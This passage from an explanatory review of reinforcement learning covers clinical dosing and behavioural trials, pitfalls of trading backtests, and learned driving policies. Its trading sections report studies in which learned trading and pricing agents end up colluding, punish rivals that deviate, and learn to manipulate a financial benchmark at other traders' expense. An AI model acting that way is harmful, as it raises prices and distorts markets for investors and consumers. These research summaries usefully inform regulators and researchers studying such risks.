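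OVISS reaches the fourth rung, but its own stress tests are the best reason to doubt it. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials. The Bottom Line is more enthusiastic and would welcome a real-world test in which a human checks each decision, but would prefer that the test use a policy trained with newer offline methods.

### No randomised trial from intensive care

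Zhao's review and the two critiques of OVISS report no randomised trial of an intensive-care policy learned by reinforcement learning. There may still have been one, since Zhao's review is selective and covers the literature only through 2025.

Other recent intensive care studies also did not use their learned policies to treat patients. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained an insulin policy called GLUCOSE on 5,228 patients. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its return at 1.29 points above the doctors' in the internal test set but only 0.39 above it in a second database. Some of this drop is expected, because Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and picked the one that scored best on the internal test set.

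A blinded panel of specialists also judged the doses for 20 patients and rated GLUCOSE at or above the level of senior intensive-care doctors. This is useful evidence that GLUCOSE's doses are sensible, but no patient received them.

### Insulin on the ward

Research on insulin dosing on ordinary wards has got further, although the most impressive trial does not count as evidence that a learned policy helps patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomised 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to doses from a computer system or from senior specialists. Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4 percent of the time with the system and 73.6 percent with the specialists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists.

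Ying and colleagues cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) for the system's method. That paper describes an XGBoost model, based on decision trees, that learned to predict the doses in hospital records. This is supervised learning, with no reward and no planning ahead. The trial is good evidence for computer-assisted dosing but provides no evidence about reinforcement learning.

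The two are easy to confuse because some of the same researchers at the same Shanghai hospital also built a system that does use reinforcement learning. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 inpatients to build a model of how glucose responds to treatment. They trained their policy, RL-DITR, on this model and also trained it to stay close to doctors' doses.

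Wang and colleagues then tried the policy on 16 inpatients for five days. Doctors could reject its advice but accepted 90.2 percent of it. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last 24 hours, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

The RL-DITR study had no comparison group, and its patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so the fall in their glucose is weak evidence for the method. In a similar single-arm study of 23 patients, glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L under the XGBoost system, which uses no reinforcement learning. RL-DITR is therefore on the fifth rung as a feasibility study, and its benefit over ordinary care is unknown.

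A wider search hasn't supplied the missing evidence. For *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues searched three databases up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials. The types of system they list include dose calculators, conversational programs and artificial pancreases, but no policy described as reinforcement learning.

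### Reminders to take medicine

Reinforcement learning has been tested in randomised trials where it chooses which message to send. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, which randomised 60 people with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. For six months, 29 received daily texts from an algorithm that learned which kinds of message, such as positively or negatively worded ones, worked for each person. The other 31 received no messages. Electronic pill bottles recorded when people in both groups took their medicine.

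Average adherence was 74.3 percent with the messages and 67.7 percent without. After adjustment for baseline differences, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 27.1. This is about twice the raw gap of 6.6 points, so the estimate from this small trial depends heavily on the statistical model. Because the control group got no texts, we also can't tell whether adherence rose because the policy learned or because patients were reminded. Adherence is also only a proxy for better health.

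### HeartSteps and the micro-randomised trial

A micro-randomised trial randomises each person every time an app could act. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) describes the first such trial of HeartSteps, a walking app. Five times a day for 42 days, the app had a 0.6 probability of sending each of 37 people a walking suggestion. This gave 7,770 randomised moments for comparing what people did with and without a suggestion.

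The design measures the immediate effect of a prompt and identifies the circumstances in which it works. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains that a trial might show, for example, that suggestions work only at home or at work, in which case the next version should send them only there. The design also avoids a weakness of hospital records, because the exact probability of every action is known. But it doesn't by itself show that a whole policy improves anyone's health, and this first trial used a fixed probability, so it had no learned policy to test.

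The second version did learn, using a form of Thompson sampling, a bandit method that sends a prompt more often the more likely it seems to help. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports early results for eight people. In the 30 minutes after each decision time, they took on average 125 more steps than in their first week, when the app sent nothing. Seven of the eight improved. But all eight had the same new app, so its novelty or a change in the weather could have caused the increase.

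The later design, a year-long micro-randomised trial set out in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, doesn't remove this problem, because every participant gets the app. It is hard to tell even whether the algorithm adapts to individuals, since chance alone can make its choices look tailored. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to examine this possibility in data from 91 HeartSteps users with high blood pressure.

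### Learned prompts against random ones

A trial needs a group that gets the same messages at random to show whether the learning matters, and the DIAMANTE trial had one. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports its results for 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19 percent in the group whose messages were chosen by reinforcement learning, 1.6 percent in the group that got random messages, and 3.9 percent in a control group that got only a weekly question about mood.

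The result is less clear than it looks because the groups started from different levels. The learned-message group went from 3,197 steps to about 3,803, and the random-message group from 3,698 to about 3,757, so they finished less than 50 steps apart. The algorithm also sent more messages, leaving out the motivational message 9 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the random group. Part of any benefit may therefore come from sending more messages. The trial had planned for 276 people, and the analysis excluded those with too little step data.

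The far larger PEARL trial (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*) randomised 13,463 users of Google's Fitbit app to no prompts, random prompts, prompts fixed by an entry survey, or prompts chosen by a contextual bandit. The table gives the extra daily steps in the bandit group, with each group measured against its own baseline.

| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
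|---|---|---|
| No prompts | +296 | +210 (p = 0.01) |
| Random prompts | +218 | +147 (p = 0.10) |
| Prompts fixed by survey | +238 | +135 (p = 0.10) |

All three differences were significant in the first month. But the primary endpoint was the second month, when only the comparison with no prompts was significant. That comparison was not among the four the researchers had specified in advance, and none of those four was significant. The interval for the advantage over random prompts runs from about −15 to +309 steps, so the trial neither establishes a lasting benefit from learning nor rules out a worthwhile one.

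The analysis covers only 7,711 people, 57 percent of those randomised (the paper reports 68 percent), because many withdrew or recorded too few steps. The researchers registered the trial only retrospectively, which makes it harder to confirm what they had planned.

PEARL may even have used its algorithm's recommendations too rarely to test them well. According to the paper's formula, the bandit picked a prompt at random 70 or 80 percent of the time, although another sentence in the paper implies that it followed its recommendation that often. If the formula is right, most of the "learned" prompts were random too.

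## Why do trading policies disappoint or misbehave in real markets?

A trading policy is hard to evaluate, even though it makes or loses money within seconds or days, much sooner than a treatment policy, which may take months to show whether it helps. A firm can try a trading policy on the real market with small orders, but profits are so noisy that several years of them may not separate skill from luck. Backtests add errors of their own, nearly all of which make a policy look better than it is.

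### Where trading firms use reinforcement learning

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to four main trading tasks. Execution policies divide up a large order. Market-making policies quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and try to earn the difference. Hedging policies take positions that offset the risk of other positions, and portfolio policies decide how much of each asset to hold. (Lending, where the main worry is unequal treatment of borrowers, is a separate matter.)

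Firms' and regulators' documents confirm only a little of this. One example is RBC's Aiden algorithms, which execute clients' share orders. Another is a Nasdaq order type whose users agree to wait briefly before they trade. The US securities regulator, the SEC, allowed Nasdaq to replace the fixed waiting times with varying ones in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023). Nasdaq (2023) announced that an AI model with more than 140 inputs would adjust them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describe this model as reinforcement learning. They also write that hedge funds often train execution policies in simulated markets before using them live, but name no fund.

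Judging by public evidence, hedging and portfolio policies are still mostly at the research stage. In 2019, Buehler and colleagues, some of whom worked at JPMorgan, published "deep hedging", a method that trains neural networks to hedge while taking trading costs into account. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025) reviewed 167 articles in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* and found the most consistent gains in market making. They conclude that careful implementation and knowledge of the market often matter more than the choice of algorithm, though part of their evidence comes from synthetic data. Firms keep their results private, and have good reason to when a policy is profitable, so the review could cover only public studies. Those studies may also leave out unprofitable policies that researchers didn't bother to publish.

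### How luck passes for skill

Traders usually judge a policy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its profit with how much that profit varies:

$$SR = \frac{\bar{r} - r_f}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average yearly return, $r_f$ the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the yearly returns. A policy that earns 8 percent a year when bills pay 3 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

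A policy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio over $T$ years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. For five years this is 0.45, so a single skill-free policy has less than a 1 percent chance of showing a ratio above 1.1. A developer who tries many policies and keeps the best one faces quite different odds. For $N$ independent attempts, the expected best ratio is approximately

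$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left[(1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

where $c$ is Euler's constant, 0.577, $e$ is 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With 100 attempts the bracket comes to about 2.5, and dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives 1.1. The best of 100 worthless policies should therefore show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 over five years. Ten attempts are enough for 0.7, and a thousand give about 1.45.

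A developer using reinforcement learning can easily make 100 attempts at a trading policy without noticing. Training from ten random starting points for each of ten combinations of reward weights and discount factor is enough. The effective number is smaller because these attempts resemble one another, but it soon reaches 100 if the developer also varies the network, the inputs and the training period. Since there is only one market history, the developer compares every attempt on the same data. The result is backtest overfitting, in which the developer fits the choice of policy to accidents of the past.

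Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR} - SR_0)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\,\widehat{SR} + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\,\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

$\widehat{SR}$ is the best policy's measured ratio per period (per day, for example, not per year), $n$ is the number of periods, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. $SR_0$, the best ratio to expect from luck alone, comes from the formula above with the actual spread of the attempts' ratios in place of $1/\sqrt{T}$. $g_3$ and $g_4$ are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which lower the result for policies that occasionally lose a great deal. The usual standard for believing that a policy has some skill is a result above 0.95.

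Suppose the best policy shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily returns that follow a normal distribution. If the developer tried only that policy, $SR_0$ is zero and the formula gives 0.9996, but if it was the best of 100, the formula gives an unconvincing 0.79. The correction works only if the developer counts every attempt, which a reader usually can't check.

A related test estimates the probability of backtest overfitting without this formula. The developer divides the history into blocks, picks the policy that performs best on half of them, and checks how it ranks on the other half. The developer repeats this for every way of choosing the halves and counts how often the chosen policy ranks below the median on the other half. A policy chosen by luck would rank below the median about half the time. This test also needs the results of every attempt, including the abandoned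 ones.

### Information from the future

A backtest can give a policy information that nobody had at the time of the trade. This look-ahead bias, which misaligned hospital records also cause, can occur even when the policy is trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of five such errors by adding them one at a time to an otherwise clean backtest.

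The study used daily prices of 439 large US companies and 186 large Chinese ones, with a separate test for each year from 2016 to 2024. Each model ranked the shares, and the backtest bought equal amounts of each share in the top tenth, at a cost of 0.05 percent per trade. In the clean version, the model used information up to one day's close, and the backtest traded at the next day's opening price. The table gives some results for forecasts five days ahead. Ridge regression is a simple linear method, momentum ranks shares by their recent returns, and an LSTM is a neural network for sequences.

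| Market and model | Clean Sharpe ratio | Added by centred averages | Added by trading at the same day's open | Added by trading at the same day's close | Added by scaling with full-sample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | 5.41 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| US, ridge regression | 0.68 | 19.43 | 21.65 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| US, LSTM | 0.25 | 4.67 | 4.26 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| China, ridge regression | 0.84 | 21.70 | 26.16 | −0.16 | 0.00 |

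Two errors caused nearly all the distortion: using centred averages and trading at the same day's open. A centred average for Wednesday includes Thursday's and Friday's prices, so it reveals where the price is going. Trading at the same day's open is just as bad, because the model uses the day's high, low and closing prices to choose a trade supposedly made that morning. The momentum model doesn't use the averages, so the first error didn't affect it, but the second did. Trading at the same day's close is also impossible, strictly speaking, but it reveals only the overnight price movement. The fifth error, using later returns to estimate which shares move together, usually had little effect.

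Any experienced trader who saw a Sharpe ratio of 20 would look for the mistake. A smaller leak of future prices that raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 is probably more dangerous, because the result is believable. Zhang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but a learned trading policy often uses the same kinds of input, and training rewards it for exploiting any future prices they contain.

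Sharpe ratios in all the clean backtests ranged from −0.20 to 0.93. Even these may be slightly too high, because the data do not fully show which companies belonged to each index on each date, and companies that later shrank or failed may be missing.

### Costs, and the policy's own effect on prices

A policy that replaces its whole portfolio every day, and pays 0.05 percent on each sale and purchase, loses 0.1 percent of the portfolio's value a day to transaction costs, or about 25 percent a year. Published results often omit these costs. Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025), in *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, cite a neural network that earned 0.46 percent a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 5.8, before costs. They also cite several surveys in which many reinforcement learning methods became unprofitable once realistic costs were included.

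Fees are easy to subtract. It is harder to account for market impact, the change in price that the policy's own orders cause. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, use a standard model of it, in which a sale of $V_t$ shares in period $t$ has two effects:

$$\tilde{S}_t = S_{t-1} - aV_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} - \kappa V_t + \text{noise}$$

The seller receives $\tilde{S}_t$ per share, which is lower than the previous market price $S_{t-1}$ because buyers demand a discount for taking so many shares at once. The market price then settles at $S_t$, which is also below $S_{t-1}$ because other traders treat the sale as bad news. In the simulation, the price starts at 10, $a$ is 0.002 and $\kappa$ is 0.001.

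Under this model, a trader who sells 100 shares all at once gets 9.80 for each and loses 20, or 2 percent of the order's value. If the trader sells 10 shares in each of ten periods, the loss is only 6.50. In a simple backtest that replays recorded prices, neither plan incurs this loss, because the prices don't react to the sales. A policy trained on the replay isn't rewarded for spreading out its sales, and may learn to trade far more than the market can absorb.

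Full order records are better than prices alone because they show how many shares buyers wanted at each price, which gives a fair estimate of how much a policy's sale would lower the price as it uses up those orders. They can't show how other traders would respond to the sale, because the later orders came from traders who never saw it. A simulator can include both effects, but the policy then learns from the assumptions about other traders' responses built into the simulator.

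### Profits in changing markets

Even without these errors, a backtest measures performance in a market that may have since changed. Regulations, technology and the mix of traders change, and a profitable pattern attracts competitors whose trading erodes the profit. McLean and Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of share returns. Deep and colleagues report that the returns were 26 percent lower outside the original study period and 58 percent lower after publication. The 26 percent fall is an upper-bound estimate of the effect of overfitting, and the further fall after publication suggests that traders learned about the predictors from the papers and traded on them.

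To reduce such surprises, developers use walk-forward tests. They train the policy on one period, test it on the next, then move both periods forward and repeat. Deep and colleagues did this with 100 US shares from 2015 to 2024. A program generated possible trades from five familiar patterns, such as a price breaking out of its recent range, and a reinforcement learning agent learned which patterns to act on. The backtest included fees, a penalty for unfavourable prices and limits on position sizes.

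Over 34 test periods the policy earned 0.55 percent a year, less than Treasury bills paid on average in that decade. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.33 and its p-value 0.34, so the profit could easily be luck. The policy made money in the volatile years from 2020 on and lost a little before that. Its largest fall from a peak was only 2.76 percent, against 23.8 percent for a fund that tracks the US market, but a small fall is expected from a policy that takes hardly any market risk.

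This example shows how slowly evidence accumulates. If the true Sharpe ratio were 0.33, a test would typically need about 35 years of returns to reach conventional statistical significance, and the market would have changed several times by then. The example covers only one system with simple rules, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't make money.

### Two learning traders in one market

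If several firms use learning policies, each policy becomes part of the market that the others learn from. Dou and colleagues studied whether such policies can end up colluding, that is, competing less and earning more as a result, without being programmed to.

Their model extends Kyle's 1985 model. In each period, a few speculators know the true value of a new asset. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts, and "information-insensitive" investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but can't tell them apart, and raises the price when there is more buying. So when one speculator orders more shares, every speculator earns less per share.

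A simplified example without noise shows the temptation. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than the market expects, and each share that either of two speculators orders raises the price by 1. If each speculator orders 4 shares, the price rises by 8 and they make a profit of 4 on each share.

| Shares ordered by A and B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 |
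| 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Ordering 4 shares each is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, because neither A nor B can gain by changing its order alone. A cartel would order 3 each, but A could then cheat by ordering 4.5, which would earn it an extra 2.25 at B's expense. If B responds by going back to 4 for a while, and A does the same, A earns 2 less in each of those periods than if both had kept to 3. If A discounts profits by 5 percent per period, one period of punishment costs it 1.90, which is less than the gain from cheating, while two periods cost 3.71, which is enough to deter it.

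Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that learn by Q-learning. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but no information about its rival. After each trade, it moved its estimate for that order 1 percent of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, calculated from the profit on that trade and a discount factor of 0.95. The programs placed mostly random orders at first, then increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and each run continued until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

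The programs earned more than the competitive profit at every level of noise. In the main experiment with little noise, they achieved about 75 percent of the possible gain from collusion, which raised their profits by about 10 percent. Prices also reflected the assets' true values less accurately, and the market became less liquid, so each order moved the price more.

### Punishment and a shared learning bias

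Two mechanisms produced these profits. The first resembles the punishment in the example. It appeared when noise was low and information-insensitive investors made up a large part of the market, because the price then reveals whether somebody traded too much. To test for it, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order to markets in which learning had finished. When this order was about 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react on average. At 2.5, 11.5 or 15 percent, both programs traded more aggressively for about two periods and then returned to restraint. The response was about equally strong at all three sizes, as expected from a rule triggered by a threshold.

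When there is a lot of noise, or there are few information-insensitive investors, neither program can infer enough from the price about what the other did, and the threat of punishment disappears. Profits remained high for a different reason. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one 9. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for the large order to 7, the program switches to small orders and, once it has stopped experimenting, never corrects the estimate. If good luck raises the estimate to 13, the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate soon comes back down. Only the underestimates last, and they affect large orders most because the profits on those orders vary more. Both programs therefore learn to trade cautiously, and each benefits from the other's caution.

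When a program learns by trading, it corrects its ratings of actions it has overrated, but not of those it has underrated. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. Learning from fixed records has the reverse problem, in which an overrated action stays overrated because nobody can try it.

As noise increases, profits fall at first because punishment becomes harder, then rise again when noise is high because over-pruning gets worse.

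Whether over-pruning counts as collusion is debatable. Responding to the paper in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how there can be collusion without an agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and one of them could earn even more for one period by cheating. They accept that some earlier researchers would not count over-pruning as collusion. The harm to other investors is similar either way, but a remedy that targets punishment between traders would not correct a learning error.

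The simulation is also very different from a real market. The speculators know the asset's exact value, and their strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of trading days, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

### Does the retaliation deter cheating?

Most of the evidence for learned punishment comes from a simpler setting, in which two sellers set prices. Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that Q-learning programs in such a market settled on high prices. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one period, its rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a scheme of reward and punishment, and many later studies adopted the same test.

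Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated that experiment in an October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, and reached a different conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, stopped their learning, and examined the resulting strategies. On average, prices were 67 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The programs also retaliated, and a one-period undercut lost money in 92 percent of pairs.

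However, when a program raised its price to the monopoly level, the rival reacted in much the same way in 960 pairs, even though a price rise gives a rival no obvious reason to retaliate. In nine out of ten pairs, the two strategies returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so any disturbance would have looked like a price war followed by a return to cooperation. The programs also failed to respond to a real threat. When they faced a hand-written opponent that would cooperate until undercut and then compete forever, 77 percent undercut it within four periods.

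The most damaging result is that a program that planned its best response to its partner's fixed strategy could raise its profit by 17.5 percent on average. The partner's reaction makes a single undercut unprofitable, but a longer plan can still be profitable. Testing one-period deviations can rule out such plans only if no deviation is profitable in any situation, including those created by earlier cheating. The usual experiment tests very few of these situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs have stopped experimenting and never discover the better plan.

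They also paired programs that had trained with different partners, and the price index fell 80 percent, from 0.67 to 0.13. This matters because trading firms would normally train their policies separately, so the policies may have no learned behavior in common when they first interact. However, Calvano and colleagues found that programs that keep learning can partly restore the high prices over tens of thousands of periods.

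The audit covers only Q-learning in one pricing game. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 percent. Newer algorithms may also learn better punishments. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural networks that choose from a continuous range of prices. In 36 percent of his tests, the programs' punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable, and the programs learned these punishments in about 50,000 periods instead of a million. Where the punishment failed, deviating typically gained only a few hundredths of a percent. These tests, too, cover only one-period deviations, so they don't resolve the audit's main objection.

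In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran a similar check on a trading market. They copied a running market, forced one trader to deviate in the copy, and compared the two markets. The Q-learning traders had reduced their orders 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one deviated, it earned more by doing so and the other did not react. The cause was over-pruning, which disappeared when Tran and Yu let the traders also learn from the profits that other orders would have made.

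This result supports Dou and colleagues on over-pruning but is only weak evidence about punishment. Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, and in Dou and colleagues' theory, punishment can't work without them. With less noise, Tran and Yu did see a reaction to cheating, but it was too weak to make cheating unprofitable. Nobody seems to have tested Dou and colleagues' low-noise market against the best possible deviation.

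Punishment may vanish when either firm replaces its policy, because it depends on behaviour that the two policies learned together. A policy that has learned to trade timidly would probably remain timid against a new rival. But any competitor with a better learning method could exploit that restraint, and trading firms have a strong incentive to find such a method.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to trade. One, trained by playing against copies of itself, took the number it was given for the asset's value and ordered that many shares. At one level of noise, these orders happened to earn 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. The model placed the same orders when it was the only speculator, so it was not colluding, but a regulator who looked only at profits would have concluded that it was.

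### Which learners can collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that two programs can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers must buy from one of them, even when both programs have no external regret. A program has no external regret if, in the long run, it earns on average at least as much as it would have by always choosing its best single action.

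Under a stricter condition, a "domination-avoiding" program learns almost never to choose dominated actions. An action is dominated if another action would have earned more in nearly every past round, whatever the rival did. When two of these programs compete, the highest prices become dominated first and both programs abandon them. The next highest prices then become dominated, and this continues until both charge close to the competitive price. Several common learning algorithms satisfy the condition.

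Q-learning counts future profits, so a program may keep a high price if it has learned that a price cut would start a price war, even though a lower price would earn more today. Accounting for future profits is also the main reason to use reinforcement learning instead of a simpler method, so banning this would remove much of the benefit.

The proof is less reassuring about trading than about pricing. It covers games without random shocks, where a bad action repeatedly loses to a better one. In a noisy market, an order of the wrong size can still beat the right one in many periods, so it may never count as dominated. Tran and Yu's results suggest that short-sighted learning doesn't prevent cartel-like restraint in such a market, since their Q-learning traders that maximized only the current period's reward held back even more than a cartel would.

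### Punishment in order execution

Execution policies affect each other by moving the market price. In the earlier example, a trader lost 6.50 by selling 100 shares evenly over ten periods. If a second trader also sells 100 shares on the same schedule, each loses 13. Either could do better by selling a bit earlier, before the other has pushed the price down, but if both do so, both are worse off.

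Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of neural-network policies in this market. Each policy's inputs included past prices and its own past trades, but not the other's trades. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly than in the competitive equilibrium, which lowered their costs. The researchers then made one policy sell more in the first period than it had learned to. The other responded by selling faster in periods 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the first still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, this punishment cost the first policy more than it had gained from the extra sales. It cost the second policy practically nothing.

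This is stronger evidence of punishment than the price wars in the pricing game, because the researchers first looked for a deviation that would be profitable if the other policy did not react. But they tested only the first trade of that deviation. They did not test the best plan against a policy that does react, which is the test the Q-learning programs failed. The 10,000 tests also come from only ten independent pairs, and the market had almost no random price movement. Realistic noise would make it much harder to distinguish price falls caused by the other policy from random ones.

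### Learning to manipulate prices

A policy can also learn to profit by manipulating prices. Suppose a trader in the same market holds a contract that pays the final price of 1,000 shares. Buying 100 shares at 10.20 each raises the market price from 10 to 10.10. The trader loses 10 on the shares but gains 100 on the contract. If the reward is total profit, reinforcement learning tends to favor this trade, because the reward counts the net gain of 90 the same as profit from an honest trade.

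In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman simulated a trader with a stake in a benchmark calculated from market prices. Deep reinforcement learning produced strategies that sacrificed trading profit to move the benchmark. A policy can't learn this from a replay of old prices, because those prices don't respond to its orders. A more realistic simulator corrects the replay's errors about market impact, but it also lets the policy learn manipulation.

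None of these studies documents a live case of a learned trading policy colluding or manipulating prices. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. As Frick recounts, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station adopted one. They had to infer adoption from changes in the stations' pricing and could not see whether the software used reinforcement learning.

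No case is known in finance, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Legally required trading controls, such as order limits, are better at stopping a runaway program than at detecting one that trades too little. Market records can arouse suspicion, as they did in 1994, when Christie and Schultz noticed that dealers in many Nasdaq shares hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. But records show only what traders did. To distinguish punishment from habit, investigators need access to the policies themselves, so that they can force one policy to cheat and see how the other responds.

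## How do learned driving policies fail, and what does the road record show?

Developers usually train a driving policy in two stages. It first learns to imitate recorded human drivers, then improves by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Some researchers skip the imitation stage and use self-play, which trains the policy in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. Both approaches have produced policies that do very well in simulation. The leading driverless cars also have a good safety record on real streets, but their operators publish little about how much of the driving comes from reinforcement learning.

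### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the two-stage method. They collected 2,000 hours of expert driving and used it to train a policy that turns camera images into steering and speed for the next half second. They then trained it further in 3,968 short scenes of dense, risky traffic, reconstructed in 3D from their recordings. The reconstructions let the simulator show what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a different path.

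The reward consisted entirely of penalties for hitting a moving or stationary object, straying too far from the human driver's path, or pointing too far from the human's direction. Any of these ended the run. Gao and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with further imitation so that the policy would keep driving like a person. They tested several mixtures of the two on 337 scenes kept out of training.

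| Second stage of training | Collision ratio | Average deviation from the human path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 2 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| 4 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.125 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 | 0.345 |

With 337 scenes, these ratios work out to about 77 crashes for imitation alone and 30 for the best mixture. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could explain much of the difference among the three mixtures, which crashed 30, 42 and 46 times.

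Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the reduction in collisions. Gao and colleagues also added training terms that directly pushed the policy to brake when it was about to hit something ahead, or to steer away from an obstacle at the side. The collision ratio was 0.089 with both these terms and the standard reinforcement learning objective, 0.187 without the objective, and 0.249 without the terms, which is no better than imitation.

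Companies say less about their methods. Waymo, the robotaxi operator, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it uses reinforcement learning and trains in closed-loop simulation, where other road users respond to what the car does. It doesn't say which driving decisions came from that training.

### Self-play without human drivers

Researchers at Apple have taken self-play furthest. For *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one neural network controls every car, truck, bicycle and pedestrian. Each simulated road user gets its own destination and reward weights, so some drive cautiously and a few run red lights. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the training gets harder by itself because the traffic improves along with the policy.

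A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated price of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. In simulation, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average one police-reported crash per 829,000 km.

These two figures aren't comparable. Every other road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, with settings that put safety first, so the test mainly shows that the copies drive well around one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked only in simulation and largely left out the task of recognising objects from sensor data.

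Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use the policy on a real car. On three sets of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the policy they studied most closely scored 29, 17 and 23 out of 100, while Gigaflow's had scored 93, 99 and 92.

The Tartu result is weak evidence against Gigaflow, because the Tartu network was a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. It also hadn't trained on CARLA's maps, whereas Gigaflow's policy had trained on variants of them. The study is valuable because its researchers watched recordings of the failures and worked out what caused them.

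### Learning a correlate instead of a cause

A policy that imitates drivers can match their actions by relying on the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the training images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings perfectly. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes, and the extra information from the dashboard has made it worse.

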